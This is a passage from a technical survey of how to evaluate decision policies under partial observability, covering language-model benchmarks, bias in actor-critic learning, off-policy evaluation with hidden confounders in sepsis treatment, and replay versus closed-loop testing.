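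The fair reference is the hardest to obtain. Exact belief updates are practical when there are few hidden states, when the hidden variables evolve independently and the belief splits into small parts, or in linear systems with Gaussian noise, where the Kalman filter computes the update. Elsewhere, evaluators have to approximate the belief with a sample of possible states and plan only a few steps ahead. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these approximations can reduce performance. It reports an all-seeing reference and an approximate fair one that plans with a correct, hand-written model of the environment. The tested policy plans in the same way, but with a model that a language model wrote as a program from some recorded episodes.

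| Task | All-seeing reference | Approximate fair reference | Tested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.639 | 0.379 | 0.433 |
| Block stacking | 0.383 | 0.256 | 0.163 |
| MineSweeper, easy | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.676 |
| MineSweeper, hard | 1.000 | 0.147 | 0.098 |

In the four-room maze, the tested policy scored higher than its fair reference. This can happen because the reference has a limited planning budget, and with only 30 episodes, some of the difference may be chance. An approximate fair reference gives a lower bound on the best fair score, apart from sampling error, and the all-seeing reference gives an upper bound. On hard MineSweeper, the bounds are about 0.15 and 1, too far apart to be useful. The board has about 150 billion possible layouts and the fair reference tracks 80 at a time, so its low score may come from poor inference, poor planning or a real lack of information.

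If nobody has a model of the environment, the evaluator can learn one from recordings, but the model's mistakes then affect the reference score. In the block-stacking task, a gripper that tries to move past the end of the row stays where it is. None of the 780 recorded steps showed this, and some of the learned programs had the gripper reappear at the other end. The policy scored zero in every episode that used a program with this error. With a correct program it averaged 0.257, almost the same as with the hand-written model on those episodes. An evaluator who used one of the faulty programs as the reference would have concluded that the task was impossible.

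### A stock-ordering task with an exact belief

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) introduces a task for language models, designed so that the belief can be computed exactly. The model manages imports for an electronics company for 26 weeks, starting with 80 units in stock and facing demand of roughly 20 units a week. Sea freight through the Suez Canal costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. The model has to explain each week's decision in a few sentences, which leaves a record of how it interpreted the situation.

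Six hidden processes drive the costs: demand, the supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. Each switches at random between a normal condition and one or more kinds of trouble, with probabilities that depend only on its current condition and how long that has lasted. The model observes an indicator of each process, but some indicators are misleading. The supplier's scorecard shows its reliability as one grade better than it is. Canal traffic drops by the same amount in a false alarm as in the first week of a real closure.

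The six processes do not influence one another, so the belief splits into six small distributions that a computer can update exactly. The model's orders do not influence the processes either, so a random seed fixes every shock and symptom for all 26 weeks in advance, and policies tested on the same seed face the same events.

The floor is a base-stock rule, which each week tops up the units in stock and on order to a fixed level:

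S = μL + zσ√L = 20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of weekly demand, L is the delivery time plus the week until the next order, and z is a safety factor that reflects how much worse it is to run out than to hold stock. The rule uses the stock count but none of the symptoms.

The fair reference updates its six distributions each week from the same report that the model reads. It then samples about 200 possible futures from these distributions, calculates the average cost of each option on a short list of orders and precautions, and chooses the cheapest. The reference is strong but not optimal, because the list contains only three order sizes (nothing, four weeks' demand and six weeks' demand). Its choices depend partly on chance, so Deb and Krishnan use its average cost over 20 runs.

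The skill score places the model's cost between the two references:

skill = (floor cost − agent cost) ÷ (floor cost − reference cost)

On seed 1, the floor cost 9,101 dollars, the reference 6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 8,539. Claude Sonnet 5's skill was 562 ÷ 2,169, or 0.26, so it gained about a quarter of what the reference gained from the symptoms. A model with a skill below zero would have saved money by following the base-stock rule.

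The score becomes unstable when the floor and the reference cost nearly the same, because the divisor is close to zero. Deb and Krishnan dropped most such seeds when they chose 50 from a pool of 200: 12 with short, separate shocks, 15 with long port congestion during a rise in demand, and 23 with three or more problems at once. On one remaining seed the floor cost less than the reference, so they left that seed out of the skill averages. Skill can also exceed 1, as it did in 33 of the 196 scored runs, because the reference minimizes expected cost and another policy can still cost less on a particular run.

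### Models that named the problem and still overspent

Deb and Krishnan tested four language models in July 2026. A smaller model read each weekly explanation and listed the problems mentioned in it. "Hidden failures named" in the table is the share of the 283 periods of trouble that the tested model mentioned after they began.

| Model | Hidden failures named | Mean skill | Median skill | Seeds cheaper than the floor | Stockouts in correctly diagnosed weeks |
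|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four named between 84 and 88% of the failures, on average within half a week, yet their mean skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two with negative means named problems slightly faster than the others. Researchers call this pattern, in which a model states the right diagnosis and then acts badly, the knowing-doing gap. (DeepSeek-V4-Pro's mean is harsher than its record, since it beat the floor on 28 seeds. A few very expensive runs pulled the average down.)

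The models failed in opposite ways. On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in week 16 that the port was badly congested, and skipped its sea order. By week 22 its shelves had been empty for two weeks, but it again ordered nothing because 104 units were in transit. The congestion it had described was holding up those units. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared. On seed 25, DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly reported a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It locked in its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units when 117 were already on the way. It finished with a skill of −1.45.

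The stockout rate only detects responses that are too small. A model that buys far too much protection seldom runs out, and the two models with negative mean skill had stockout rates as low as any. The rate also depends on how severe the trouble is. Every model ran out more often in the weeks it diagnosed correctly than in the troubled weeks it missed (34% against 19% for Claude Sonnet 5), presumably because severe trouble is easier to notice. A better measure would compare each model's stockouts with those of the fair reference in the same weeks.

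Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at choosing actions, not at estimating the hidden state. The skill score alone cannot establish this, since a model may draw worse conclusions than the reference from the same report. The conclusion therefore depends on the written explanations, which are a coarse measure of belief. The detection rate does not penalize false alarms, so a model that reported trouble everywhere would be credited with naming every failure at once. Such a model would probably also overspend, and the two weakest models both named failures quickly and spent heavily.

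A model can also identify a problem without knowing how long it will last. Port congestion lasts about five weeks on average, given its probabilities. The reference has the true probabilities, but the models received only a verbal description that didn't say how long congestion tends to last. When Claude Sonnet 5 skipped its order in week 16, it planned to reconsider the next week "once conditions hopefully ease". Waiting was not foolish given that expectation. Some apparent failures to act on knowledge may therefore be due to missing knowledge, and the comparison with the reference is less fair than it seems, even though both receive identical observations. A reference that started out unsure of the probabilities and learned them along the way would not have this advantage.

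A model may also have worked out more than its written answers show. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained simple classifiers to read hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, from the internal activations of three open models. The classifiers were more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. Acting optimally on the classifiers' readings would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games, which supports the idea of a knowing-doing gap in those models. The skill figures are also limited because each model played each seed only once, so we don't know how much its cost would vary between attempts. The difference of 0.85 between the best and worst averages is probably too large to be noise, but results for single seeds may not be reliable.

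A more direct test would be to give the model a correct belief and measure whether its score rises. The evidence so far is mixed. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that access to beliefs improved performance when agents saw only part of the state. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) likewise argues that language-model agents lack a sufficient statistic of their history. But when Sobotka and colleagues put the decoded beliefs into the prompt, the models did not play consistently better. Whether a correct belief helps probably depends on the task and the model. The test would take little extra work in the stock-ordering task, because the reference already computes the belief every week.

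### Good policies that training fails to find

A learned policy can fall short of the fair reference because its form is too limited (it may have no memory, for example) or because training missed a good policy of that form. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) calls these losses the policy-class gap and the learning gap, and calculates both in a control problem simple enough to solve exactly.

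The task is to hold a position v near zero by applying a push u, while a hidden force z also moves it:

dv/dt = z + u

dz/dt = −z − 0.3v + random noise

The policy's score is the average of v² + u², and lower is better. The policy observes the position v exactly, 20 times per unit of time, but never observes z. It pushes back in proportion to the position, u = −kv, so the gain k is the only parameter learned in training.

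| Controller | Gain k | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal controller with a Kalman filter | n/a | 0.1989 |
| Best memoryless policy | 1.65 | 0.2196 |
| Where actor-critic learning settles | 24.79 | 0.2964 |

The best memoryless policy's score is 10.4% higher than the optimum, where lower is better. This difference is the policy-class gap. The learning gap is larger, with the learned policy scoring 35% higher than the best memoryless one. The optimum is a fair reference because its score was calculated for a controller that estimates the force from past positions, although Gözel introduces it as a controller that observes everything. Estimating the force rather than observing it hardly matters in this problem, because the force can be inferred almost completely from the movement of v. By the standard formula, a controller that saw z directly would score at least 0.196.

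The fault comes from how the learner estimates future costs. In actor-critic learning, a critic estimates the future cost from each observation, and an actor adjusts the policy to reduce it. Here the critic fits θv² plus a constant, which is the right shape for this problem. It learns by adding the cost of the latest step to its own estimate for the next position.

In the long run, the hidden force puts back on average whatever movement the push removes. An observer who sees only v therefore sees displacements that barely fade, with a correlation r of about 0.996 between successive positions. The fitted curvature is

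θ = h(1 + k²) ÷ (1 − βr²)

where h = 0.05 is the time step and β = 0.9975 discounts each later step. At the best gain the divisor is only 0.011, and θ comes out at 16.7. The true value, averaged over the hidden force, is 1.11. The critic has no term for the force, so it attributes the persistence to the position, and being away from zero looks 15 times as costly as it is. The actor raises the gain to avoid that imaginary cost until the real cost of pushing outweighs it. A critic that sees the full state during training removes the bias, and learning then settles at the best gain.

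These results describe the average update, and Gözel does not prove that learning ends up where that update is zero. All six simulated runs that started at the best gain did move away from it, but slowly, reaching about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps.

### Why a longer lookahead helped and memory did not

Many learning algorithms have a setting, λ, that controls how long they add up observed costs before relying on the critic's estimate for the rest. In this problem, the hidden force's influence lasts about one unit of time, while λ = 0.9 corresponds to adding up costs for about half a unit and λ = 0.99 to about four. With the longer lookahead, most of the force's effect appears in the observed costs, so the critic's error matters much less. At the calculated resting point, the cost is 33% higher than the best memoryless policy's at λ = 0.9 and 1.5% higher at λ = 0.99.

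No value of λ is safe in every environment. At λ = 0.97, the excess is 30% in the standard problem but only 4% if the hidden force fades twice as fast. Across the variations Gözel calculated, the excess had halved once the lookahead was 1.9 to 3.4 times as long as the force's influence lasted.

Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm. Some received only the current position, and others received the last 32 positions, enough to estimate the force. The table gives the median cost of five runs of ten million steps each.

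| λ | Current position only | Last 32 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

The extra positions made almost no difference at λ = 0.9 and little at 0.99. They should have allowed a cost close to 0.199, but no run beat the best memoryless policy at 0.2196. The networks had a usable history but did not learn to use it. This does not show that memory is useless against the bias, and recurrent networks have not been tested. In an earlier program of Gözel's, networks with 32 positions reached the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9 in shorter runs, and the reason for the discrepancy is unknown.

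The percentages are specific to this problem. The policy-class gap is small because the current position is nearly enough to act well, whereas in the two-door problem a policy without memory loses 12.66 points. Even in the control problem, the resting gain depends on details of the hidden force. Gözel tried five kinds of random force with the same strength and correlation over time, and the gain varied by a factor of 3.4, although the cost stayed within 7% of the same limit. The mechanism could arise wherever a critic sees only part of the state and learns from its own estimates, but we can't use a linear problem with a quadratic cost to estimate how large the bias would be in a walking robot.

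Evaluators can look for a learning gap without computing an optimal policy exactly. If a policy with memory scores below a memoryless policy given the same observations, missing information cannot explain the difference. Evaluators can also retrain the policy with a longer lookahead, or with a critic that sees the simulator's full state, while leaving the policy's observations unchanged. If the score rises, at least that much of the shortfall came from training.

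## Estimate the score from logged data

Every score so far came from episodes in which the tested policy acted. In an intensive care unit, each episode is a patient's treatment, and a bad policy could kill patients before anyone knew its score. Off-policy evaluation estimates the score of a new policy, called the target policy, from records of another policy's actions. The policy that produced the records is called the logging policy and is often a group of doctors. Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate what would have happened if the target policy's actions had taken effect, whereas a replay test of a driving policy runs on a recording that the policy's actions cannot change.

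In medicine this estimate is often the only evidence. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) reviewed 50 healthcare studies that trained policies on historical data. Three tested their policies in a prospective human trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 relied on the historical data alone.

### Reweighting the records

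In the score J = Σₕ P(h) V(h), each P(h) multiplies the world's chance probabilities by the policy's action probabilities. Write π for the target policy, μ for the logging policy, and hₜ for everything recorded before action aₜ. The world's part is the same under both policies, so it cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

w(h) = P_π(h) ÷ P_μ(h) = Πₜ π(aₜ | hₜ) ÷ μ(aₜ | hₜ)

Substituting this into the score gives

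J(π) = Σₕ P_π(h) V(h) = Σₕ P_μ(h) w(h) V(h)

The right-hand side is an average over the kind of episodes in the records, so the importance-sampling estimator multiplies each recorded episode's total reward by its weight w and takes the mean. This requires no model of the world and no hidden state, but the logging policy must sometimes take every action the target policy would take in the same situation (coverage). The values of μ must also be correct, and V(h) must be the same under both policies.

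Estimating a policy's score by reweighting logged records can take far more data than running the policy. For example, if the logging policy tossed a fair coin between two actions at each of 20 steps, a given deterministic policy matches all 20 actions in a record with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. A matching record gets a weight of 1,048,576 and all the others get zero. With 100,000 records, there is a 91% chance that none of them matches, and the estimate is then zero however good the policy is. If the policy succeeds half the time, estimating its success rate with a standard error of five percentage points takes about 210 million logged records, compared with 100 episodes of running the policy.

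Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this the curse of horizon. Their error bound for n records grows with √(Cᴴ/n), where C is the largest ratio of π to μ at any step and H is the number of steps. The problem is mild when the target policy stays close to the logging policy. If the logging policy had chosen the target's action 90% of the time, 12% of the 20-step records would match the target's actions at every step.

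Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. This keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded rewards but introduces a small bias. If only one record matches, the estimate is that record's reward, and it looks no different from an estimate based on thousands of records. Evaluators should therefore report the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², which is 1 in that case.

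Jiang and Xie point out that the coin-toss problem ought to be easy, because if the world has only one state, a moderate number of records is enough to estimate each action's reward. Fitted Q-evaluation uses this idea by training a function to predict the total future reward from the current state and action, using the recorded reward plus the function's own prediction for the next state under the target policy. It can join pieces of different episodes because, once the state is known, the past doesn't affect what happens next. With partial observations, two episodes can look the same at the joining point but differ in a hidden variable. Treating the whole history as the state avoids this mistake, but then almost no two episodes share a state, and the amount of data needed becomes exponential again.

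### An unrecorded variable that reverses a ranking

More records cannot help if the logging policy acted on information that nobody recorded. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors can see the severity but don't record it. They treat 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones. Treatment raises survival from 0.4 to 0.6 in severe cases and leaves it at 0.9 in mild ones. A thousand patients would divide as follows.

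| | Treated | Survived | Untreated | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 450 | 270 | 50 | 20 |
| Mild | 50 | 45 | 450 | 405 |
| In the records | 500 | 315 (0.63) | 500 | 425 (0.85) |

Treating everyone would give a survival rate of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.75, and treating no one would give 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65. Treatment looks harmful in the records, where survival is 0.63 with treatment and 0.85 without, because the treated patients were mostly the severe ones. Severity is a confounder, a variable that affects both the action and the outcome.

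Importance sampling fails here because the evaluator would use the wrong treatment probabilities. Half the patients in the records received treatment, so an evaluator would set μ to 0.5 and weight each treated patient by 2, which gives 0.63. With the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the same formula gives (270 ÷ 0.9 + 45 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.75, but that calculation requires knowing which patients were severe.

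The doctors resemble the privileged teacher of a walking robot, whose actions depend on facts the student never receives. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) creates the same situation in the video game Pong. The recorded expert saw the whole screen, but the learner's copy of the recordings hid the opponent. The expert tended to hit the ball to the centre only when the opponent was stuck in a corner, so centre shots looked better in the recordings than they are. Standard learners trained on these recordings never found an effective policy.

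Before using any estimate, an evaluator should therefore find out what information the logging policy had access to. If the policy was a program whose complete inputs are in the log, as with many robots and software agents, its actions cannot have depended on anything unrecorded, so any hidden variables in the world don't confound the records. If people made the decisions, it is safer to assume that hidden variables do confound the records.

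### Using proxies for the missing variable

A recorded variable that depends on severity can partly stand in for it. Suppose the records include a blood test that is positive in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 370 test positive. If s of them are severe, then

0.8s + 0.2(500 − s) = 370

and s = 450. The same calculation for the 315 treated survivors, of whom 225 test positive, shows that 270 were severe. Survival among severe treated patients is therefore 270/450, or 0.6, although no record identifies a single severe patient. Repeating this for the untreated recovers the whole table.

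The method assumes that the test result depends only on severity and that, among patients of equal severity, neither the treatment decision nor survival depends on the result. If the doctors also treated patients because they had tested positive, the equations would be wrong. The test's error rates were known here, but when they are unknown, a second proxy can be used instead. In long records, earlier and later measurements can serve as the two proxies. The test must also be informative, because the solution divides by the difference between the positive rates in severe and mild cases, which here are 0.8 and 0.2. If those rates were 0.55 and 0.45, random error would be magnified six times as much.

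Methods that extend this idea to sequences of decisions also assume that the logged actions depended only on the hidden state, as Zhang and Jiang (2025) note in *Statistical Tractability of Off-Policy Evaluation of History-Dependent Policies in POMDPs*. A doctor whose decisions also depend on yesterday's chart violates this assumption.

### Using the future to stand in for the hidden state

When the logging policy used only recorded information, the remaining difficulty is that fitted Q-evaluation needs the state, which the records don't contain. A future-dependent value function replaces the state with the recorded observations and actions that follow it. The function gives each possible future a number, chosen so that the average over the futures from any hidden state equals that state's value.

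In the two-door problem, suppose the target policy would open the right-hand door now. That is worth 10 if the tiger is on the left and −100 if it is on the right. The record shows that the logging policy listened again instead, with 85% accuracy. Assigning 33.6 to a left sound and −123.6 to a right sound gives the correct averages:

0.85 × 33.6 − 0.15 × 123.6 = 10

0.15 × 33.6 − 0.85 × 123.6 = −100

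The numbers are more extreme than any real reward because they have to compensate for misleading sounds. If the sounds were 70% accurate, the numbers would be 92.5 and −182.5, and random variation in the records would affect the estimate more. If the sounds were completely random, no numbers would work. Outcome coverage requires that futures differ enough between hidden states.

The log does not record the states, so the evaluator can check only the averages of these equations after different histories, not the equation for each state. Those averages depend on the belief after each history. If every history left the same belief, there would be one equation for two unknowns. Belief coverage is the requirement that the logged histories produce sufficiently varied beliefs. Its exact measure is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of bbᵀ, where b is the belief written as a column of probabilities.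 This eigenvalue is 0.245 after one listen at 85% accuracy, 0.08 after one listen at 70%, and zero without listening.

Zhang and Jiang had identified both conditions in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* (2024). When these conditions hold and both policies are memoryless, the number of records needed grows only polynomially with episode length. The method extends to policies with a little memory, but coverage deteriorates quickly as memory grows, a problem they call the curse of memory.

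### Why policies with long memories need a model

Zhang and Jiang proved in 2025 that no model-free method can evaluate every history-dependent policy with a polynomial number of records, even if the logging policy is memoryless and each observation identifies the state. They call an evaluation method model-free if it uses the target policy's outputs only for histories that appear in the records. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and future-dependent value functions are all model-free in this sense.

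The proof uses two policies that choose between left and right. Both go left at every step until the last, when one goes left again and earns 1 and the other goes right and earns 0. After any history that contains a right move, they act identically. If a fair coin chose the logged actions, the records almost certainly contain no history that is all left up to the last decision. The policies then act the same on every logged history, so a model-free method must give them the same estimate, which is off by at least half a point for at least one of them. The number of records needed to tell the policies apart doubles with each added step. Yet the rules of this environment are simple and, in the proof, completely known, so running both policies in a simulation would immediately show the difference.

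A model-based method fits a POMDP, including its hidden states, by choosing the candidate model that makes the records most probable, and then runs the target policy in it. This can test the policy on histories that the logging policy never produced. Zhang and Jiang proved that this method needs only a polynomial number of records in several settings where every model-free method fails.

| Logging policy | Target policy | How the hidden state shows itself | Model-free | Model-based |
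|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | Memoryless | In one observation or a longer future | Possible | Possible |
| Memoryless | Uses history | In one observation or a longer future | Impossible | Possible |
| Uses history | Uses history | In one observation | Impossible | Possible |
| Uses history | Uses history | Only in a longer future | Impossible | Unknown |

The claim that estimation is possible assumes coverage and a list of candidate models that includes the true one. The candidates must also not be too flexible. In another of Zhang and Jiang's constructions, the candidates treat every sequence of past actions as a separate hidden state. One candidate predicts everything correctly and another is wrong about a single sequence, but both fit the records equally well until that sequence appears in them. Allowing only models whose observations carry information about their hidden states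 avoids this problem. If none of the allowed models is exactly right, the error bound grows with the misfit.

A more common shortcut is to fit a model that treats observations as if they were states. Chaudhari, Thomas and da Silva (2023) give an example of how this fails in *Learning Models and Evaluating Policies with Offline Off-Policy Data under Partial Observability*. Two states look the same, but the action "up" earns 10 in one and −10 in the other. One policy always reaches the first state and another always reaches the second. A model fitted to the first policy's records predicts a reward of 10 for "up", which is 20 too high for the second policy, however many records there are. They correct the model by applying importance weights to the records. This brings back some of the variance, which they reduce by limiting how many steps each weight covers.

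These results matter most for agents and robots with complete logs. The table doesn't cover hospital records, because doctors respond to the patient's history and to things nobody records.

### Sensitivity bounds

If the confounder has no good proxy, the records do not determine the score, but they can still limit it to a range. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) uses the marginal sensitivity model, which assumes that the odds of treatment given only the records differ by at most a factor Γ from the odds given both the records and the hidden variable. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the treatment example, the recorded odds are 1 to 1 and the true odds are 9 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 9 for mild ones, so the correct Γ is 9.

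For each Γ, the evaluator looks for the hidden probabilities that give the lowest and highest scores while still being consistent with the records. At Γ = 9, a treated patient's true chance of treatment could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, so the patient's weight could be from 1.1 to 10, but the weights must still average 2. The estimate is lowest when the large weights go to patients who died and highest when they go to patients who survived.

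| Largest allowed Γ | Survival if everyone is treated | Survival if no one is treated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.630 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.473 to 0.723 | 0.775 to 0.888 |
| 3 | 0.420 to 0.753 | 0.700 to 0.900 |
| 9 | 0.350 to 0.794 | 0.472 to 0.917 |
| No limit | 0.315 to 0.815 | 0.425 to 0.925 |
| True value | 0.750 | 0.650 |

At Γ = 2 the intervals do not overlap, and the worse policy appears better. The intervals begin to overlap at about Γ = 2.5. At the correct value of 9 they contain both true scores but no longer show which policy is better. The result therefore depends on choosing Γ well, and Γ cannot be determined from the records alone. It has to come from people who know how doctors decide, or from a comparison with the influence of recorded variables.

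The "no limit" row assumes nothing about the doctors. Its lower ends show the score if every patient who received the other action would have died. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim use the same worst case at every step of a sequence, so the pessimism can accumulate quickly. The resulting lower bound can still be useful for training. In twelve Atari games with partly hidden screens, a learner that maximised it did better than standard Q-learning on the same recordings.

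Ignoring a confounder can also cause larger errors for some groups than for others. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) reports tests on a sepsis simulator in which 20% of patients have diabetes, but the evaluator's data omit diabetes status. Value estimates that assumed no confounding were inaccurate, and the errors were much larger for the diabetic patients.

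### Sepsis treatment policies

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has become the standard test case for off-policy evaluation. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about the doses. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a policy learned from intensive care records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how it works. The researchers divided the stays of 17,083 patients into four-hour blocks and assigned each block to one of 750 states. For each state, the policy recommends one of 25 dose combinations, made up of five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor.

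Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate that the policy had a higher value than the doctors' decisions. They also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations. The review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* took such results to suggest that AI dosing "exceeds by many-fold the lifetime experience of human clinicians".

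Higher survival among patients whose care matched a policy does not show that the policy is better. In the treatment example, 85% of patients whose care matched the policy "treat no one" survived, compared with 63% of the others, yet that policy is the worse of the two. Adjusting for recorded severity reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. One serious confounder is the decision to move a dying patient to palliative care, because doctors may then withdraw treatment for reasons that aren't in the recorded measurements. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) warns that a policy can learn to imitate this pattern, and that a standard accuracy measure does not detect the imitation.

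Logged data may also cover a learned policy's choices poorly. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* reports that doctors avoided vasopressors about 85% of the time and that learned policies distributed their choices differently. As a result, few records match a learned policy for long. In *Smart Imitator*, the doctors' own policy has an effective sample size of 37,915, while the seven learned policies have between 80 and 1,266. The best learned policy, with an effective sample size of 860, has an estimated mortality of 11.87%, compared with 21.36% for the doctors, and a stated margin of 0.01 percentage points. Even 860 independent patients would leave a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the stated margin cannot include the uncertainty from having so few relevant patients.

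The four-hour blocks lose information that the hospital recorded. Frost and colleagues looked at intensive care patients on insulin for cases where a glucose reading preceded a change of dose within the same block. In over 70% of them, the usual processing reversed the order, so the reading that prompted the change appeared to be its result. They then trained policies on data from 30 simulated diabetic patients and ran them in the simulator, which gave true scores to compare with the estimates. Policies trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Fitted Q-evaluation on the blocked data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. On the original, irregularly timed data, its estimates were fairly accurate.

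The size of the error may not carry over to sepsis, because the simulator had fewer variables than a real patient and the times between decisions were random. But the direction of the error is worrying, because the same processing corrupted both the policy and the test that should have exposed the policy's flaws. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) compared block lengths on sepsis records. One- and two-hour blocks gave the best and most stable results overall, though the pattern depended on the training setup.

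*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) studies a narrower question, which makes coverage easier. Its policy decides each hour whether to start vasopressin in patients already receiving another drug. The researchers trained it on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The policy would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the evaluation, while doctors started it in 31%.

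The policy's estimated advantage under weighted importance sampling was 31 points of a composite reward (95% interval 15 to 52). In 628 held-out patients from the original hospitals, it was 15 points (interval −48 to 129). In a separate analysis, the odds of death were 19% lower when the doctors' decisions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 raised the odds ratio to 0.91 (interval 0.79 to 1.11). The results were no longer statistically significant with two-hour blocks or with equal weights for the parts of the reward.

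Kalimouttou and colleagues also calculated an E-value, which is the strength an unrecorded confounder would need to explain the whole association. It was 1.46, so a confounder that raised both the chance of agreeing with the policy and the risk of death by 46% would be enough. By the same formula, raising both by about 27% would be enough to make the interval include no effect. Severity in the treatment example is a much stronger confounder, since it makes treatment nine times as likely and quadruples the risk of death among the treated. The records omitted the source of the infection and when doctors brought it under control, and either might plausibly be a strong enough confounder to explain the association. Consistent results across hundreds of hospitals do little to rule out confounding, because doctors everywhere respond to how ill a patient looks.

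Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before bedside use. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care physician quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. The study does give a specific, testable reason to try earlier vasopressin.

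Some researchers now estimate the score in more than one way. *EHR-MPC* (2026) reports both weighted importance sampling and runs in a simulator learned from patient records. Importance sampling has high variance when the evaluated policy differs from the one that produced the data, and the simulator may be inaccurate. Because these weaknesses are different, agreement between the two estimates is some reassurance about both. But both methods use the same records, so an unrecorded confounder can bias both estimates in the same direction.

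### When an interval is narrow enough to act on

A new policy is worth adopting only if the lower end of its interval exceeds the score of current practice by enough to justify the change. The score of current practice needs no reweighting, because the records came from it. In the treatment example, it is 740 survivors out of 1,000, or 0.74. An interval from 0.76 to 0.90 would pass even though it is wide, and one from 0.73 to 0.75 would not.

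An interval that reflects only random error is too narrow. It should also cover a plausible amount of hidden confounding and the results of other reasonable choices of block length, reward and model. Nobody knows the right Γ, so it helps to calculate the value at which the conclusion would change. "Treat no one" appears to beat current practice until Γ reaches about 2.5. If doctors can see how ill their patients are, their odds of treating could easily differ by more than that. The apparent gain of 11 points is therefore no reason to stop treating people, and stopping would actually lower survival by 9 points.

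Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends checking coverage first and, if it is poor, delaying deployment until more data are available. The most useful new data often come from small additions to routine practice. Doctors could record their impression of severity before choosing a treatment, which would make the confounder an observed variable. Where two treatments seem equally good, the hospital could, with consent, choose between them at random, so that μ is known exactly. The developers could also restrict the policy to small departures from current practice, which raises the effective sample size.

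How narrow the interval must be also depends on the decision it will inform. An odds ratio of 0.81 with an E-value of 1.46 can justify a randomised trial, which a monitoring board can stop early if patients do worse, but not giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients without a trial.

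## Choose between replay, simulation and real trials

Hospitals often have to judge a treatment policy from records of what doctors did, but developers of cars and robots can usually run the policy itself. They can replay recorded observations to it, or they can run a closed-loop test, in simulation or on the real machine, where the policy's actions affect what it sees next. Replay takes few resources and gives the same result every time, while real trials are slow and can cause damage, so an evaluator needs to know how far replay and simulation can replace real trials.

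### Why small errors grow once the policy acts

In a replay test, a policy's mistakes don't affect what it sees next, because the images were recorded while a human drove. On the road, if the policy lets the car drift towards the kerb, its next images are taken from beside the kerb. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy that departs from the experts it learned to copy can reach situations that are rare in its training data, where further errors take it off the route or into a collision.

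Suppose a policy takes ten steps a second and makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 while it is on course, so its replay accuracy is 99.9%. If it gets back on course within a second of each mistake, it spends about 1% of a two-minute drive (1,200 steps) off course. If it cannot recover from a mistake, it has a 30% chance of finishing on course (0.999¹²⁰⁰) and spends on average 42% of the drive off course. The replay score is the same in both cases because replay includes no observations from off course.

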